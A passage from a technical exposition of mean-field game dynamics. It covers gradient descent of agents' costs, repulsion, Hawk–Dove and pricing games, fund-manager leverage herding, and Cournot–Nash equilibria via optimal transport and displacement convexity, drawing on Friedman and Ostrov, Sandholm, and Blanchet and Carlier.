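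When 30 per cent of agents are at 0 and 70 per cent are at 1, an agent at 1 gains 0.30, because only the agents at 0 are any distance away. An agent at 0 gains 0.70, so anyone at 1 could gain another 0.40 by jumping to 0. But an agent who moves left gradually from 1 first approaches the mean, 0.7, where the gain falls to 0.21. The gain doesn't get back to 0.30 until x = 0.4. At 1 the downhill direction in cost points out of the interval, so the agent stays there.

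The split is also stable under small disturbances. If nobody moves by more than about 0.23, everyone who started at 1 is still to the right of the new mean and everyone who started at 0 is still to its left, so they all move back. The population does not return to the 30/70 split if a few agents jump from one end to the other. If 1 per cent of the population jumps from 1 to 0, for example, the resulting 31/69 split is also stationary, so the population stays there and does not continue towards 50/50.

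In other stationary states, some agents are exactly at the mean, where their cost is at a maximum. In the extreme case, all agents are at the same point. These states are unstable because an agent displaced slightly from the mean keeps moving away from it.

The game has a potential, U = −V, which is −0.25 at the even split and −0.21 at 30/70. To get from the 30/70 split to the even split, 20 per cent of the population must move from 1 to 0. If they move together, U rises to about −0.19 when they reach 0.625, then falls. Each uneven split is therefore a local minimum of U as long as every agent may move only a short distance, and there is a continuum of such splits.

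Yet U is convex under mixing, and the cost is Lasry–Lions monotone. Blending the 30/70 density into the 50/50 density lowers U throughout, but gradient dynamics can't blend densities because they only move agents.

The stuck population is also worse off. The average gain is 2V, or 0.42 at the 30/70 split and 0.50 at the even one. Unlike the commuters, these agents never raise the average cost as they descend, but they stop too early.

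### Changing how gains grow with distance

Now let the gain be |x − y| or |x − y|^0.5 instead. At the two ends nothing changes, because the distances there are 0 and 1 and every power leaves them alone. What changes is the landscape in between. At the 30/70 split, an agent's gains are:

| Gain from an opponent | At 1 | At 0.99 | At 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x − y)² | 0.300 | 0.294 | 0.700 |
| \|x − y\| | 0.300 | 0.304 | 0.700 |
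| \|x − y\|^0.5 | 0.300 | 0.368 | 0.700 |

In the second and third games, even a small step away from 1 lowers an agent's cost, so the uneven split does not persist once the clumps are spread out slightly.

When the cost depends on |x − y|, an agent at x moves with velocity 2F(x) − 1, where F(x) is the fraction of agents at or below x. Agents therefore move away from the median rather than the mean, and the median by definition has half the population on each side. Friedman and Ostrov conclude that the population reaches the even split from any start with finite density at the median. This condition excludes a clump of agents at the median, which would put a kink in the cost there and leave its slope undefined.

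Agents keep their order as they move, so each one travels at constant speed. The agent at the 60th percentile moves right at 0.2 per unit of time. Agents near the median move very slowly, and the fraction that has not yet arrived at time t can be as large as about 1/(2t). The population converges to the correct state, but not exponentially fast.

With |x − y|^0.5, a little extra distance helps most when an opponent is close, so agents mostly try to move away from local crowds. Friedman and Ostrov find numerically that the population stays spread out, with a higher density near the ends. A density proportional to [x(1 − x)]^(−3/4) makes the cost equal at every action, so it is a Nash equilibrium. It puts about 31 per cent of agents in each outer tenth of the interval.

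Whether gradient dynamics finds an equilibrium here depends on the shape of the cost landscape near the agents' current actions, so local Nash equilibrium is the natural concept for its end states. Friedman and Ostrov used this concept to characterise steady states in 2010. They also found sufficient conditions for the population to converge over time, with particular attention to games that have a potential. The squared-distance game has a potential and its populations converge, so a general convergence theorem can't guarantee a full Nash equilibrium without a further condition, such as convexity in the agent's own action.

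### Mixtures of two strategies

Games with two pure strategies satisfy that condition. Let x be the probability with which an agent plays the first strategy. Let α be the amount by which the first strategy beats the second against an opponent who plays the first, and β the amount by which the second beats the first against an opponent who plays the second. Then

v = αM − β(1 − M).

The landscape is a straight line in x, and its slope at any point shows which end is best. All agents therefore move at the same velocity, so the density moves without changing shape unless it meets an end, where it piles up. The velocity is zero when the mean is μ* = β/(α + β), and Friedman and Ostrov prove that the outcome depends on the signs of α and β.

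**Both α and β are negative** in Hawk–Dove, where two animals contest a prize and each does better by fighting if the other yields and by yielding if the other fights. Friedman and Ostrov take α = −3 and β = −7, which would arise if the prize were worth 14 and losing a fight cost 20. Then v = 7 − 10M, and the mean probability of fighting converges exponentially to μ* = 0.7.

The final distribution depends on the initial one. If everyone begins at 0.2, everyone ends at 0.7. A population spread evenly from 0 to 0.4 ends spread evenly from 0.5 to 0.9. A population spread evenly over the whole interval shifts right by 0.225, so 22.5 per cent of agents finish at 1 and the others lie evenly between 0.225 and 1.

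This multiplicity differs in kind from the one in the repulsion game. When the mean is 0.7, the landscape is flat, so nobody can gain by changing and all these distributions are Nash equilibria. Evolutionary game theorists have usually assumed either that every individual mixes with probability μ* or that a fraction μ* always plays the first strategy and the rest always play the second. Friedman and Ostrov instead predict that the initial variety persists around a shifted mean, and they consider laboratory data roughly consistent with this.

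Agents with different actions can reach the same endpoint of the interval, and they then stay together because agents with the same action have the same velocity. In another of the paper's examples, the cost is ½(x − t + 1)², so the best action starts at −1, outside the interval, and rises steadily. If agents start evenly spread over the interval, 72 per cent of them are at 0 by t = 1. The best action then enters the interval, and these agents follow it together.

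If **both are positive**, the game is a coordination game, in which each strategy is best against itself, and the mean moves away from μ*. Suppose matching on the first strategy pays 3, matching on the second pays 7, and a mismatch pays nothing. The threshold μ* is again 0.7. A population with an initial mean of 0.75 ends with everyone at 1, earning 3 each, while one that starts at 0.65 ends with everyone at 0, earning 7 each. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, so gradient dynamics reaches an equilibrium here, though not necessarily the better one. The population reaches equilibrium in finite time because agents speed up as the mean moves away from the threshold.

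The same thing happens in the common project from growth theory if contributions have a fixed upper limit and a constant marginal cost a₁. Everyone has the same velocity, M − a₁. If the initial average contribution is above a₁, everyone ends up contributing the maximum, and if it is below a₁, everyone ends up contributing nothing.

**Opposite signs.** One strategy is then better whatever the opponent does, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and everyone reaches it in finite time.

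### Rules that let agents jump

Most evolutionary game theory concerns agents who occasionally reconsider and can switch to any action, however distant. Sandholm calls a rule for switching actions Nash stationary if its resting states are exactly the Nash equilibria. He compares several rules by this standard and by how much agents have to know.

Under the best-response rule, starting from the 30/70 split, agents at 1 who reconsider move straight to 0. If they reconsider at unit rate, the share at 1 is 0.7e^(−t), which reaches one half at t ≈ 0.34. The two ends are then equally good, and the population stays at that even split. The rule is Nash stationary, but a tiny change in costs can reverse everyone's choice, and Sandholm doubts that simple agents have the precise information the rule requires.

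Pairwise comparison requires much less. A reconsidering agent draws one alternative at random and, if it is better, switches with a probability proportional to the improvement. For an agent at 1 in the 30/70 split, every action below 0.4 is better, so two draws in five can lead to a switch. Cheung (2014), in *Pairwise comparison dynamics for games with continuous strategy space*, proves that this rule is Nash stationary on a continuum of actions, given mild continuity conditions. She also proves global convergence in potential games and global stability in contractive games, which is what economists call games with a Lasry–Lions monotone cost. The repulsion game belongs to both classes, so its population converges to the even split.

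Imitation is not Nash stationary either, but it fails at different states from gradient dynamics. If everyone uses the same action, there is nobody different to copy, so the population stays there even when a better action exists. At the 30/70 split, agents at 1 see that agents at 0 do better, and copying moves the population to 50/50. If agents start between 0.4 and 0.6, imitation moves half of them to 0.4 and half to 0.6, where they stay, while gradient dynamics moves them on to 0 and 1. Sandholm notes that in games with finitely many actions, the resting states of imitation that are not Nash equilibria are never locally stable. Such states are a more serious problem for gradient dynamics because they can be locally stable.

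| Rule | What an agent must know | From the 30/70 split | Rests only at Nash equilibria? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | slope at own action | stays | no |
| Best response | costs of all actions | reaches 50/50 | yes |
| Pairwise comparison | own cost and one other | approaches 50/50 | yes |
| Brown–von Neumann–Nash (switch to actions that beat the average) | average cost and one other | approaches 50/50 | yes |
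| Imitation | own cost and another agent's | approaches 50/50 | no |
| Logit | costs of all actions, with errors | approaches a symmetric density, highest at the ends | no, but close to them if errors are small |

### Why small noise is a slow remedy

Under the logit rule, agents choose an action with probability density proportional to exp(−Φ/σ), so the population has the same stationary densities as under gradient dynamics with noise. The repulsion game has only one stationary density, proportional to exp((x − ½)²/σ), with half the agents on each side. Noise therefore removes the uneven splits under both rules, but it takes much longer under gradient dynamics, because a logit agent can cross the interval in one move while a gradient agent must be carried over the cost peak by noise.

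At the 30/70 split, the cost is −0.30 at 1 and −0.21 at the top of the hill, a barrier of 0.09. Agents near 1 soon settle into a local density proportional to exp(−Φ/σ), so their density at the top is exp(−0.09/σ) times their density at 1. Only the few agents at the top can cross, so the typical wait grows like exp(0.09/σ). This factor is about 8,100 when σ = 0.01, and halving σ squares it to about 66 million.

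The barrier also grows as the population approaches an even split. If a share p of agents is at 0, the mean is 1 − p, and an agent at 1 has to cross a barrier of p². The barrier is 0.16 when 40% of agents are at 0, and nearly 0.25 close to the even split. For σ = 0.01, the factors for these two barriers are about 9 million and 72 billion, so in practice the population would stop well short of 50/50. Stronger noise brings it to an even split quickly but leaves more agents between the ends. At σ = 0.1, the density at the ends is only 12 times the density in the middle.

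In Hawk–Dove, agents have no cost barrier to cross. Once the mean is near 0.7, the cost landscape is almost flat, and agents spread by ordinary diffusion in a time of order 1/σ. Even very weak noise eventually erases the initial variety, and the population settles at a density roughly proportional to e^(2.67x), about fourteen times as high at 1 as at 0.

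## Pricing and fund leverage: how a smooth population can bunch up in finite time

In the quadratic games, agents approach one another but never meet, and on a bounded interval they form clumps only at the ends. In other games, a spread-out population gathers at an interior point in finite time. The transport equation then breaks down, because a clump has no density, and the model needs a further principle to determine what the clump does next.

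### When the density stays smooth

In one dimension, the rate mΔΦ at which the density around a moving agent changes is mΦ''. If Φ averages a pairwise cost c(x,y) over opponents, then Φ'' averages the second derivative of c(x,y) in x. If that derivative never exceeds B, the density around the agent grows by at most a factor of e^{Bt} by time t, which can be very large but is finite.

Friedman and Ostrov use this to prove that neither the density m nor its slope can become infinite in finite time if actions range over the whole line, c(x,y) has bounded second and third derivatives in x, and the initial density has a bounded slope. The bound on the third derivative helps control the slope of m. If B bounds both derivatives, the slope at time t is at most e^{2Bt} times the sum of the initial slope and the initial density on the same path. The theorem rules out shocks, which are moving points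 where either m or the fraction F(x) of agents at or below x jumps.

The paths in this argument are called characteristics. The partial differential equation reduces to ordinary differential equations along each characteristic, so one can solve it path by path. In the games so far, the characteristics are the agents' own paths.

All the quadratic games meet the theorem's conditions on the cost, including attraction with cost (x − y)².

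### A cost with a kink

Now let the cost be |x − y|, so that agents still want to be close together. Its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at x = y, and the theorem doesn't apply. An agent at x has velocity

v = 1 − 2F(x),

because everyone above pulls it up and everyone below pulls it down, all with the same strength.

If the population starts evenly spread between 0 and 1, the agent who starts at x₀ has a fraction x₀ of the population at or below it. The agent keeps that rank, so its position at time t is x₀ + (1 − 2x₀)t. Until t = ½, the population stays evenly spread over an interval that shrinks from both ends at unit speed. At t = ½, every agent is at the point ½.

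For other starting densities, Φ'' = 2m, so the density around an agent obeys dm/dt = 2m². A density that starts at m₀ is m₀/(1 − 2m₀t) at time t and becomes infinite at t = 1/(2m₀), so denser parts of the population collapse sooner. When Friedman and Ostrov simulate a smooth start with two dense parts, two clumps form by t = 0.3 and merge before t = 1. Any two agents pull on each other equally, so the dynamics conserve the mean, and the final clump forms there rather than at the initial median, where Friedman and Ostrov place it. If 30 per cent of agents start at 0 and 70 per cent at 1, they meet at 0.7, while the median is 1.

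Whether a population can collapse in finite time depends on how sharp the pairwise cost is at short distances. If half the population is at each of two points a distance r apart, and the pairwise cost is g(r), the gap closes at speed g'(r), so the time until the two halves meet is the integral of 1/g'(r) from zero to the initial distance. From a distance of 1, the time is 1 for g = r, 4/3 for g = r^1.5 and infinite for g = r². *Concentration of mass of solutions to aggregation–diffusion equations* (Karch, Krawczyk and Lanar, 2026) summarises the general theory, in which the same integral appears. A pairwise cost with a continuous second derivative never produces a collapse in finite time, but an attractive cost that behaves like |x − y|^k near zero can whenever k is below 2.

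### Undercutting a rival

A pricing game leads to the same blow-up formula by another route. Two sellers compete for one buyer, who takes the lower price. Making the sale costs the winner q, and the loser pays nothing. Averaged over possible rivals, a seller who charges x earns x − q times the fraction of rivals who charge more, so

Φ(x,m) = −(x − q)(1 − F(x)) and v = 1 − F(x) − (x − q)m(x).

The term 1 − F is the benefit of a slightly higher price when the seller still wins, and (x − q)m is the loss from letting more rivals undercut the seller. Friedman and Ostrov adapt the game from an unpublished paper on foragers who must decide when to visit a berry patch. The berries ripen over time, but only the first visitor gets any. In that version, x is the ripeness of the berries when the forager visits, and q is the cost of a successful trip.

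The velocity now depends on the density itself, and this separates the characteristics from the agents' paths. Writing out the transport equation gives

∂m/∂t + [1 − F − 2(x − q)m] ∂m/∂x = 2m².

The bracket is the speed of a characteristic. At prices above q, characteristics move down relative to the sellers, as a traffic jam can travel backwards while its cars go forwards. Along a characteristic, dm/dt = 2m² again, so a density that starts at m₀ becomes infinite at t = 1/(2m₀), unless the characteristic meets another first.

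Such collisions can prevent the blow-up. If q = 0 and prices start evenly spread from 0 to 1, the formula gives a blow-up at t = ½. The cheapest sellers first raise their prices, to as much as 0.25, and leave nobody below them. Characteristics run into this lower edge of the population. If F stays continuous, then by t = √2 − 1, or about 0.41, the edge has absorbed every characteristic that started inside the interval, and the density there is only 5.8. After that it meets characteristics that started from the top price, where sellers lag behind because they make almost no sales and have almost no slope to follow. The lowest price then falls roughly as 1/(8t). At t = 5 it is 0.025, and 2 per cent of sellers still charge more than 0.5. Prices approach cost, as in Bertrand's model of price competition, but they never bunch completely in finite time.

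That calculation assumes that shocks in this game are jumps in the density and not in F. Friedman and Ostrov's simulations suggest that this is true, but when they wrote, nobody had proved that the equation has a solution after shocks form, or that there is only one.

### Continuing past the collision

The theory is complete for the attraction game. Intuitively, everyone stays at ½ after t = ½, but the equation alone doesn't establish this, because 1 − 2F has no single value where F jumps from 0 to 1. Friedman and Ostrov resolve this by appealing to the imperfect information of real agents. They add a little noise to each agent's movement, solve the resulting equation, and let the noise strength σ go to zero.

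With noise, F obeys

∂F/∂t + (1 − 2F) ∂F/∂x = σ ∂²F/∂x²,

whose solutions stay smooth. On the whole line, a population with mean ½ settles at F(x) = 1/(1 + e^{−(x − ½)/σ}). For σ = 0.01, this puts 90 per cent of agents within 0.03 of ½, and as σ shrinks they all end up there. Karch and colleagues prove a related result for costs that behave like |x − y|^k with k between 0 and 2. They consider symmetric populations that start sufficiently concentrated around their centre. For any fixed σ the density remains bounded. But over a fixed period, the average share of agents within a distance of order σ^{1/k} of the centre stays above a positive constant as σ goes to zero, so the peak density grows without limit.

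Two conditions identify the vanishing-noise solution, so there is no need to solve the noisy equation. They apply when an agent's velocity depends on time, its action and its rank F, but not on the density. Friedman and Ostrov used them in 2010 to prove that solutions exist and are unique for a broad class of games.

The entropy condition is that characteristics may run into a shock but never out of one. It settles a case left open in the repulsion game, where agents gain |x − y| and all start at the same interior point. Velocities are 2F − 1, so characteristics just below the clump move down and those just above it move up. If the clump persisted, it would be a shock with characteristics running out of it, which the condition rules out. The agents therefore spread out immediately and evenly over an interval whose ends each move outward at unit speed.

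The Rankine–Hugoniot condition gives the speed of a clump as the jump in the flux divided by the jump in F, where the flux is the integral of the velocity over F. So a clump moves at the average velocity of the ranks it contains. This happens because noise, however weak, keeps shuffling the agents inside the clump, and each of them spends equal time at every rank.

*The small noise limit of order-based diffusion processes* (Jourdain and Reygner, 2013) considers any finite number of agents whose velocities depend only on their rank. It proves that, as the noise vanishes, the agents travel at constant speed until they collide, then stick together and continue at the speed that conserves their total momentum.

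One can also reach the same continuation without noise. In *Equivalence of gradient flows and entropy solutions for singular nonlocal interaction equations*, Bonaschi, Carrillo and colleagues (2013) prove that, for the costs |x − y| and −|x − y| on the line, the solution picked out by the entropy condition is the steepest descent of the potential in Wasserstein distance. The distance between two such solutions never grows, so a population has only one possible future, even after a collapse.

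### Fund managers

Friedman and Ostrov apply these tools to managers who choose how much leverage to take. A manager with leverage x holds x units of a risky asset per unit of capital, borrowing if x exceeds 1 and selling short if x is negative. The risky asset returns r more than a safe one, where r is a positive constant for now. Leverage also brings a risk of bankruptcy, which costs ½cx². Managers compete on relative performance, and each one loses a for every unit they fall behind a rival (envy) and gains b for every unit they are ahead (pride). Friedman and Ostrov assume a is larger than b, citing evidence that poor relative results harm managers more than good ones help them.

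With positive returns, the rivals ahead are those with higher leverage, so

Φ(x,m) = ½cx² + ar ∫_{y>x} (y − x) m(y) dy − br ∫_{y<x} (x − y) m(y) dy,

v = r[a(1 − F) + bF] − cx.

A manager with higher leverage has fewer rivals above them and less incentive to increase it, so any two managers with different leverage move closer together and reach the same leverage in finite time. With r = 0.04, a = 8, b = 1 and c = 0.3, values from one of the paper's simulations, managers whose leverage starts evenly spread between 0 and 1 all reach a leverage of about 0.55 at t ≈ 2.4.

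The clump then contains every rank from 0 to 1, and the average of v over these ranks is ½(a + b)r − cx. By the Rankine–Hugoniot condition this is the clump's velocity, so its leverage converges exponentially to

x̂ = (a + b)r/(2c),

or 0.6 in the example. Other initial distributions lead to the same place, possibly after several clumps have formed and merged.

If returns are negative, the managers with the most leverage perform worst, and they cut their leverage fastest. The formula for x̂ still holds but now gives a negative value. With r = −0.01, a = 15 and b = 8, everyone ends up selling short, with leverage of −0.38, or leaves the market if short selling is forbidden. When r varies over time, managers who have clumped together stay together, and their leverage rises and falls with r. But the model takes r as given, so it describes how managers herd in a boom or a crash, not how their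 trading might cause one.

### Why the midpoint?

Suppose everyone has leverage z. A manager who raises their own leverage slightly gains at the rate br − cz, and one who lowers it gains at the rate cz − ar. Neither pays if

br/c ≤ z ≤ ar/c,

and since Φ is convex in x, no larger change pays either. Every clump in this range is a Nash equilibrium. In the example the range runs from 0.13 to 1.07, and the dynamics choose its midpoint.

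When the managers meet at 0.55, they are already at a Nash equilibrium, so none of them can gain by moving alone. Yet the clump moves on to 0.6, which is odd for agents who descend their own costs. For smooth costs every Nash equilibrium is stationary, but here each manager sits at the bottom of a V, where the slope of the cost is undefined, and the vanishing-noise solution doesn't stay there. Noise scatters the managers slightly, so each spends half the time behind the others, feeling the stronger upward pull, and half the time ahead, feeling the weaker one. The average of the two pulls moves the clump.

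The game also has a potential,

U(m) = ∫ [½cx² − ½(a + b)rx] m dx + ¼(a − b)r ∬ |x − y| m(x) m(y) dx dy,

and it is smallest when everyone is at x̂. From any other clump in the equilibrium range, moving a few managers doesn't lower U to first order, but moving all of them together towards x̂ does. Steepest descent of the potential and separate selfish descent therefore come apart at a kink. In a short time step, a minimisation for the whole population carries the clump along intact, while a manager who minimises alone stays put.

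The selection happens quickly even when the noise is weak, because agents only have to change places within the clump. The clump's width and the time needed to shuffle it are both proportional to σ. For σ = 0.001 in the example, the width is about 0.007 and the shuffling time about 0.05. In the uneven splits of the repulsion game, by contrast, agents had to climb a cost barrier, which took exponentially longer as the noise weakened.

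It does require that noise separate the managers at close range. Suppose a manager regards a rival as ahead only when the rival's leverage is higher by more than some tolerance δ, and otherwise feels the weaker pull b. If the noise is so weak that the clump is much narrower than δ, nobody in it feels behind, and the clump drifts to the bottom of the range, br/c. If managers instead feel behind until they lead by δ, the clump drifts to the top, ar/c. However small the tolerance and the noise are, the equilibrium the population reaches depends on which is smaller.

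The managers must also be alike. Jourdain and Reygner show that when velocities depend on who is ahead, and not only on rank, two agents who stick together need not spend equal time in each order. For example, if two managers both have b = 1, but one has a = 8 and the other a = 4, their velocities stay equal only if the more envious one is behind 30 per cent of the time. They come to rest at a leverage of 0.41, whereas the average of their separate midpoints is 0.47.

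Friedman and Ostrov's earlier work reaches a different conclusion about a similar game. In their 2007 model of status spending, consumers who feel more envy than pride also have a continuum of equilibria in which everyone makes the same choice, but they report that the initial distribution determines which one the population reaches. Averaging over ranks would single out one point in that game too, so the difference seems to lie in how one continues the dynamics after agents clump, rather than in the preferences.

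## Choosing a location under congestion: convergence with a known rate

When crowding raises agents' costs enough, they move away from places that are too dense, so they don't form clumps like those of the fund managers. If the rest of the cost is convex, gradient dynamics then converges to a Nash equilibrium from any starting point, at a known rate.

The model comes from the mathematicians Adrien Blanchet and Guillaume Carlier. In *Optimal transport and Cournot-Nash equilibria*, they imagine people choosing where to go on holiday. Someone who lives at θ and goes to x pays

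c(θ,x) + f(m(x)) + ∫ φ(x,y) m(y) dy + v(x).

The first term is the cost of travel. The second is congestion, where f increases with the density of visitors at x. The third is an interaction cost, averaged over everyone else's destination y. If people like company, φ(x,y) is smallest when y = x. The last term covers anything else about the place, such as its distance from the sea. Each person's type is their home θ. The distribution of types, p, is fixed, and m is the distribution of destinations.

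When agents have different types, an equilibrium has to specify which types go where. A Cournot–Nash equilibrium is a joint distribution of types and locations in which every agent's location minimizes the cost for their type, given m. If everyone has the same type, this is the mean-field Nash equilibrium of the earlier sections.

The usual proof that an equilibrium exists uses a fixed-point theorem, which requires that costs change little when agents move little. Local congestion violates this requirement, because if evenly spread agents gather into many tiny clusters, nobody moves far but the density inside the clusters can rise without limit. So Blanchet and Carlier look for a function to minimise instead.

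### From travel costs to a potential

At equilibrium, no reassignment of agents that leaves m unchanged can reduce total travel costs. Such a reassignment doesn't change the total costs of congestion, interaction or the places themselves. Each agent already had the lowest cost available to them, so the overall total cannot fall, and therefore total travel costs cannot fall either.

The equilibrium assignment therefore solves an optimal transport problem, which is to carry the distribution p to the distribution m as cheaply as possible. Write T(m) for the minimum cost, and let F be the integral of f. The potential is

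J(m) = T(m) + ∫ F(m(x)) dx + ½ ∬ φ(x,y) m(x) m(y) dx dy + ∫ v m dx.

The derivative of the double integral at x is the average over y of ½[φ(x,y) + φ(y,x)]. If φ is symmetric, so that φ(x,y) = φ(y,x), this average is the interaction cost for an agent at x.

Blanchet, Carlier and Nenna (2018), in *Computation of Cournot-Nash equilibria by entropic regularization*, tell the same story about doctors deciding where to settle, and a version with two regions is easy to solve. Suppose 70 per cent of doctors come from the north, moving costs 0.2, and the congestion cost in each region equals its share of all doctors. If nobody moves, a northerner pays 0.7 at home and would pay 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 in the south. Northerners leave until the north's share n is 0.6, when both options cost 0.6. The potential is

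0.2(0.7 − n) + ½n² + ½(1 − n)²

for n up to 0.7, and its derivative, 2n − 1.2, is zero at the same point. (As with the commuters, the total cost is lowest elsewhere, here at n = 0.55.)

Blanchet and Carlier prove that any minimiser of J, combined with the cost-minimising assignment, is an equilibrium. The converse can fail, because an equilibrium may be a critical point of J without being a minimum. Machado, Mazanti and Pfeiffer (2025), in *From Nash to Cournot–Nash Equilibria via Γ-Convergence*, treat the potential as a function of the whole joint distribution. Its derivative at (θ,x) is the cost to type θ of being at x. They show that a joint distribution with finite total cost is an equilibrium exactly when no reassignment of agents lowers this potential to first order.

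The swapping argument only works if crowding affects all types equally. If it affects some types more than others, a swap changes total crowding costs, and the equilibrium assignment need not minimise travel. *Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations* (2026) allows such differences when there are finitely many strategies, but it uses optimal transport to find socially optimal assignments for given flows, not to find equilibria.

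### Displacement convexity

The obvious way to prove that the equilibrium is unique is to show that the potential is convex under mixing. Congestion makes the potential more convex, but a preference for being near others makes it less so. With f(m) = m, a sufficient condition is that the double integral of φ² be below 1. For φ(x,y) = a(x − y)² on the interval from 0 to 1, this holds when a is below √15, or about 3.9. When a exceeds 6, the congestion and interaction terms together are not convex under mixing.

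Robert McCann's notion of displacement convexity gives a better result here. Mixing and displacement are two ways to turn one arrangement of a crowd on a long street into another. In mixing, the people in the first arrangement fade out while those in the second fade in. In displacement, everyone walks at constant speed from their place in the first arrangement to a place in the second. The pairing of places minimises the average squared distance, so people on a street keep their order. A potential is displacement convex if it is a convex function of time along every such displacement.

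We can check each part of the potential separately. If v is convex, its value along a straight walk is convex in time. Likewise, if φ is convex, its value for a pair of walkers is convex in time. For congestion, consider a small group with mass δ that occupies a length ℓ of the street. Its density is δ/ℓ, so it contributes ℓF(δ/ℓ) to the potential. As the group walks, ℓ changes linearly in time, and ℓF(δ/ℓ) is a convex function of ℓ whenever F is convex. In d dimensions, McCann's condition is that s^d F(s^(−d)) be convex and non-increasing in s. F(m) = m^p satisfies this for p > 1, and so does F(m) = m ln m. With φ(x,y) = a(x − y)², the potential is therefore displacement convex for every positive a, however strongly people prefer to be near each other.

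The case m ln m covers noise, because noise of strength σ affects the density exactly as a congestion cost of σ ln m does. If the potential is displacement convex, so is the free energy.

Congestion is convex only along walks that use the best pairing. If everyone on the street walks to their mirror image, they all meet in the middle, where the density becomes infinite. Displacement monotonicity has to hold for every pairing, so a congestion cost can have a displacement convex potential without being displacement monotone. The same is true of the repulsive cost −|x − y| on a line. Convexity along the best pairing is enough for what follows.

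### One equilibrium, and a rate

Suppose first that all agents have the same type, so the potential is U, as in earlier sections. Let the walk from m₀ to m₁ run from s = 0 to s = 1. U is λ-displacement convex if its second derivative in s is at least λW2(m₀,m₁)² along every such walk. This holds if v has curvature of at least λ everywhere and the other terms of U are displacement convex.

The first derivative of U at the start of the walk is the average of ∇Φ(x,m₀)·(x' − x), where x' is the destination of the agent at x. If m₀ is stationary and actions range over the whole space, every slope is zero and so is this average. Convexity then gives

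U(m₁) ≥ U(m₀) + (λ/2) W2(m₀,m₁)²

for every m₁. So a stationary state is the unique minimum of U. At a minimum, moving a few agents anywhere, however far, can't lower U to first order, so the state is a Nash equilibrium. The uneven splits of the repulsion game, stationary but not Nash, cannot occur here.

Now let two populations, m and m', both follow gradient dynamics, and pair their agents in the best way. Half the squared distance between the populations changes at a rate of at most

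−average of (x − x')·[∇Φ(x,m) − ∇Φ(x',m')].

The average is the amount by which the first derivative of U rises over the walk from m' to m, so it is at least λW2². Hence

W2(m(t), m'(t)) ≤ e^(−λt) W2(m(0), m'(0)).

If m' starts at the equilibrium, it stays there, so the bound gives a rate at which m approaches the equilibrium. The excess of U over its minimum decays at least as fast as e^(−2λt), because λ-convexity also makes the dissipation at least 2λ times the excess. Blanchet and Carlier state that the population converges under suitable conditions but give no rate.

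With many types on a line and a travel cost of ½(x − θ)², the same argument works if agents start in the same order as their homes, and the travel cost alone then gives λ = 1. In higher dimensions, the travel cost is convex along paths on which each type moves in a straight line from its location in one population to its location in the other. Blanchet and Carlier use these paths to prove that the equilibrium is unique. But the paths need not be the shortest ones between the two populations, so the proof of the rate doesn't carry over directly.

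### The commuters again

The departure-time game is the simplest example. Measuring x in hours from eight o'clock, the cost is

Φ(x,m) = ½x² + m(x).

At equilibrium, m(x) = K − ½x² wherever this is positive, which is an interval of half-width a with K = ½a². The total mass is (2/3)a³, and setting it to one gives a = (3/2)^(1/3) ≈ 1.14 and K ≈ 0.66. Any departure time outside [−a, a] costs more than K, so this is a Nash equilibrium, and it exists without noise.

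No other state is stationary. In a stationary state, the cost must be constant across each interval that agents occupy, so the density there is again a constant minus ½x². The density must also fall to zero at both ends of the interval, since a sudden drop would push agents outward. Each occupied interval is therefore centred on 0, and there can be only one because two would overlap.

The private cost ½x² has curvature 1, so λ = 1. In this game we can also compute the dynamics exactly. The crowding terms cancel in the average, so the mean departure time M obeys dM/dt = −M. If the population starts as a parabola of half-width R, it remains one, and

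R(t)³ = 3/2 + (R(0)³ − 3/2) e^(−3t).

If everyone starts an hour later than at equilibrium, they are still three minutes later than at equilibrium at t = 3. This matches the guaranteed rate exactly, so the bound cannot be improved. Errors in the spread shrink faster. A population initially spread between 7:30 and 8:30 has a half-width of 0.5 hours, which grows to 1.13 hours by t = 1, about a minute short of its final value.

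In that squeezed population, the cost between 7:30 and 8:30 is 1.5 − 5.5x², so it has a local maximum at eight o'clock and isn't convex in the agent's own action. The population still converges because displacement convexity is a property of the potential, not of the cost function at any one stage of the dynamics.

Congestion alone does not guarantee convergence. If we replace ½x² with the cost from the game with two valleys and keep m(x), agents in the shallow valley spread out and fill it to some level, like water. The valley holds almost a third of the population before it overflows at the hilltop, so any smaller fraction can stay there forever. Yet this game has only one Nash equilibrium, with everyone in the deep valley at a cost of about −1.5.

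### Each time step is an equilibrium

Jordan, Kinderlehrer and Otto introduced a scheme for the Fokker–Planck equation in 1998. At each step, a population with density m moves to the density m' that minimises U(m') + W2(m,m')²/(2τ). Blanchet and colleagues note that the holiday problem is very close to a single step of this scheme. If an agent's type is its current position, and moving from x to y costs |x − y|²/(2τ), then the distance term is the travel cost T(m'), and the whole expression is the potential J.

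Each step is therefore a Cournot–Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game. An agent at x chooses y to minimise

|x − y|²/(2τ) + Φ(y,m').

The density here is the new one, so agents correctly anticipate how crowded their destination will be at the end of the step. They ignore all later steps. Setting the derivative to zero gives

y − x = −τ∇Φ(y,m'),

and as τ shrinks, agents move with velocity −∇Φ. Gradient dynamics is the limit of a sequence of such equilibria as the periods become very short.

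For the commuters, averaging this equation shows that each step divides the mean by 1 + τ. One step with τ = 1 multiplies the mean by 0.5, ten steps with τ = 0.1 by 0.386, and continuous descent over the same total time by 0.368.

Each step is a Nash equilibrium, but the limit can get stuck in a state that isn't one because moving has a cost. In the original two-valley game, without congestion, an agent at 1 weighs its cost at every location against the cost of moving there. For τ above about 1.8, the agent jumps to the deep valley and lands near −1.67. Below that value, it stays at 1. As τ goes to zero, the cost of a jump of any fixed length grows without limit, so only gradual downhill moves remain.

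### Interactions that are not symmetric

If φ is not symmetric, the game may have no potential, but it still has one if φ is symmetric up to terms that don't involve the agent's own action. *From Nash to Cournot-Nash equilibria via the Monge-Kantorovich problem* (Blanchet and Carlier, 2014) includes a simulation with φ(x,y) = 10(2x − y − 0.4)², where x is the agent's own action. Expanding the square and dropping the terms that don't involve x leaves −40xy, which is symmetric, plus a private cost of 40x² − 16x, so this game has a potential.

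For games without one, Blanchet and Carlier (2014), in *Remarks on existence and uniqueness of Cournot-Nash equilibria in the non-potential case*, study best-reply iteration. All agents jump to their best location given the current m, which produces a new m, and then they jump again. This method suits quadratic travel costs and an interaction cost that is smooth and convex in the agent's own location. Suppose that the curvature of the interaction cost is at least λ, the determinant of one plus its second-derivative matrix is at most D, and the density of types is at most P. Let L measure how strongly the slopes respond to a change in m. If

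D·L·P < 1 + λ,

each round of jumps brings any two populations closer together by at least a fixed factor, measured by the average distance agents must travel to turn one into the other. The iteration then converges to the only equilibrium.

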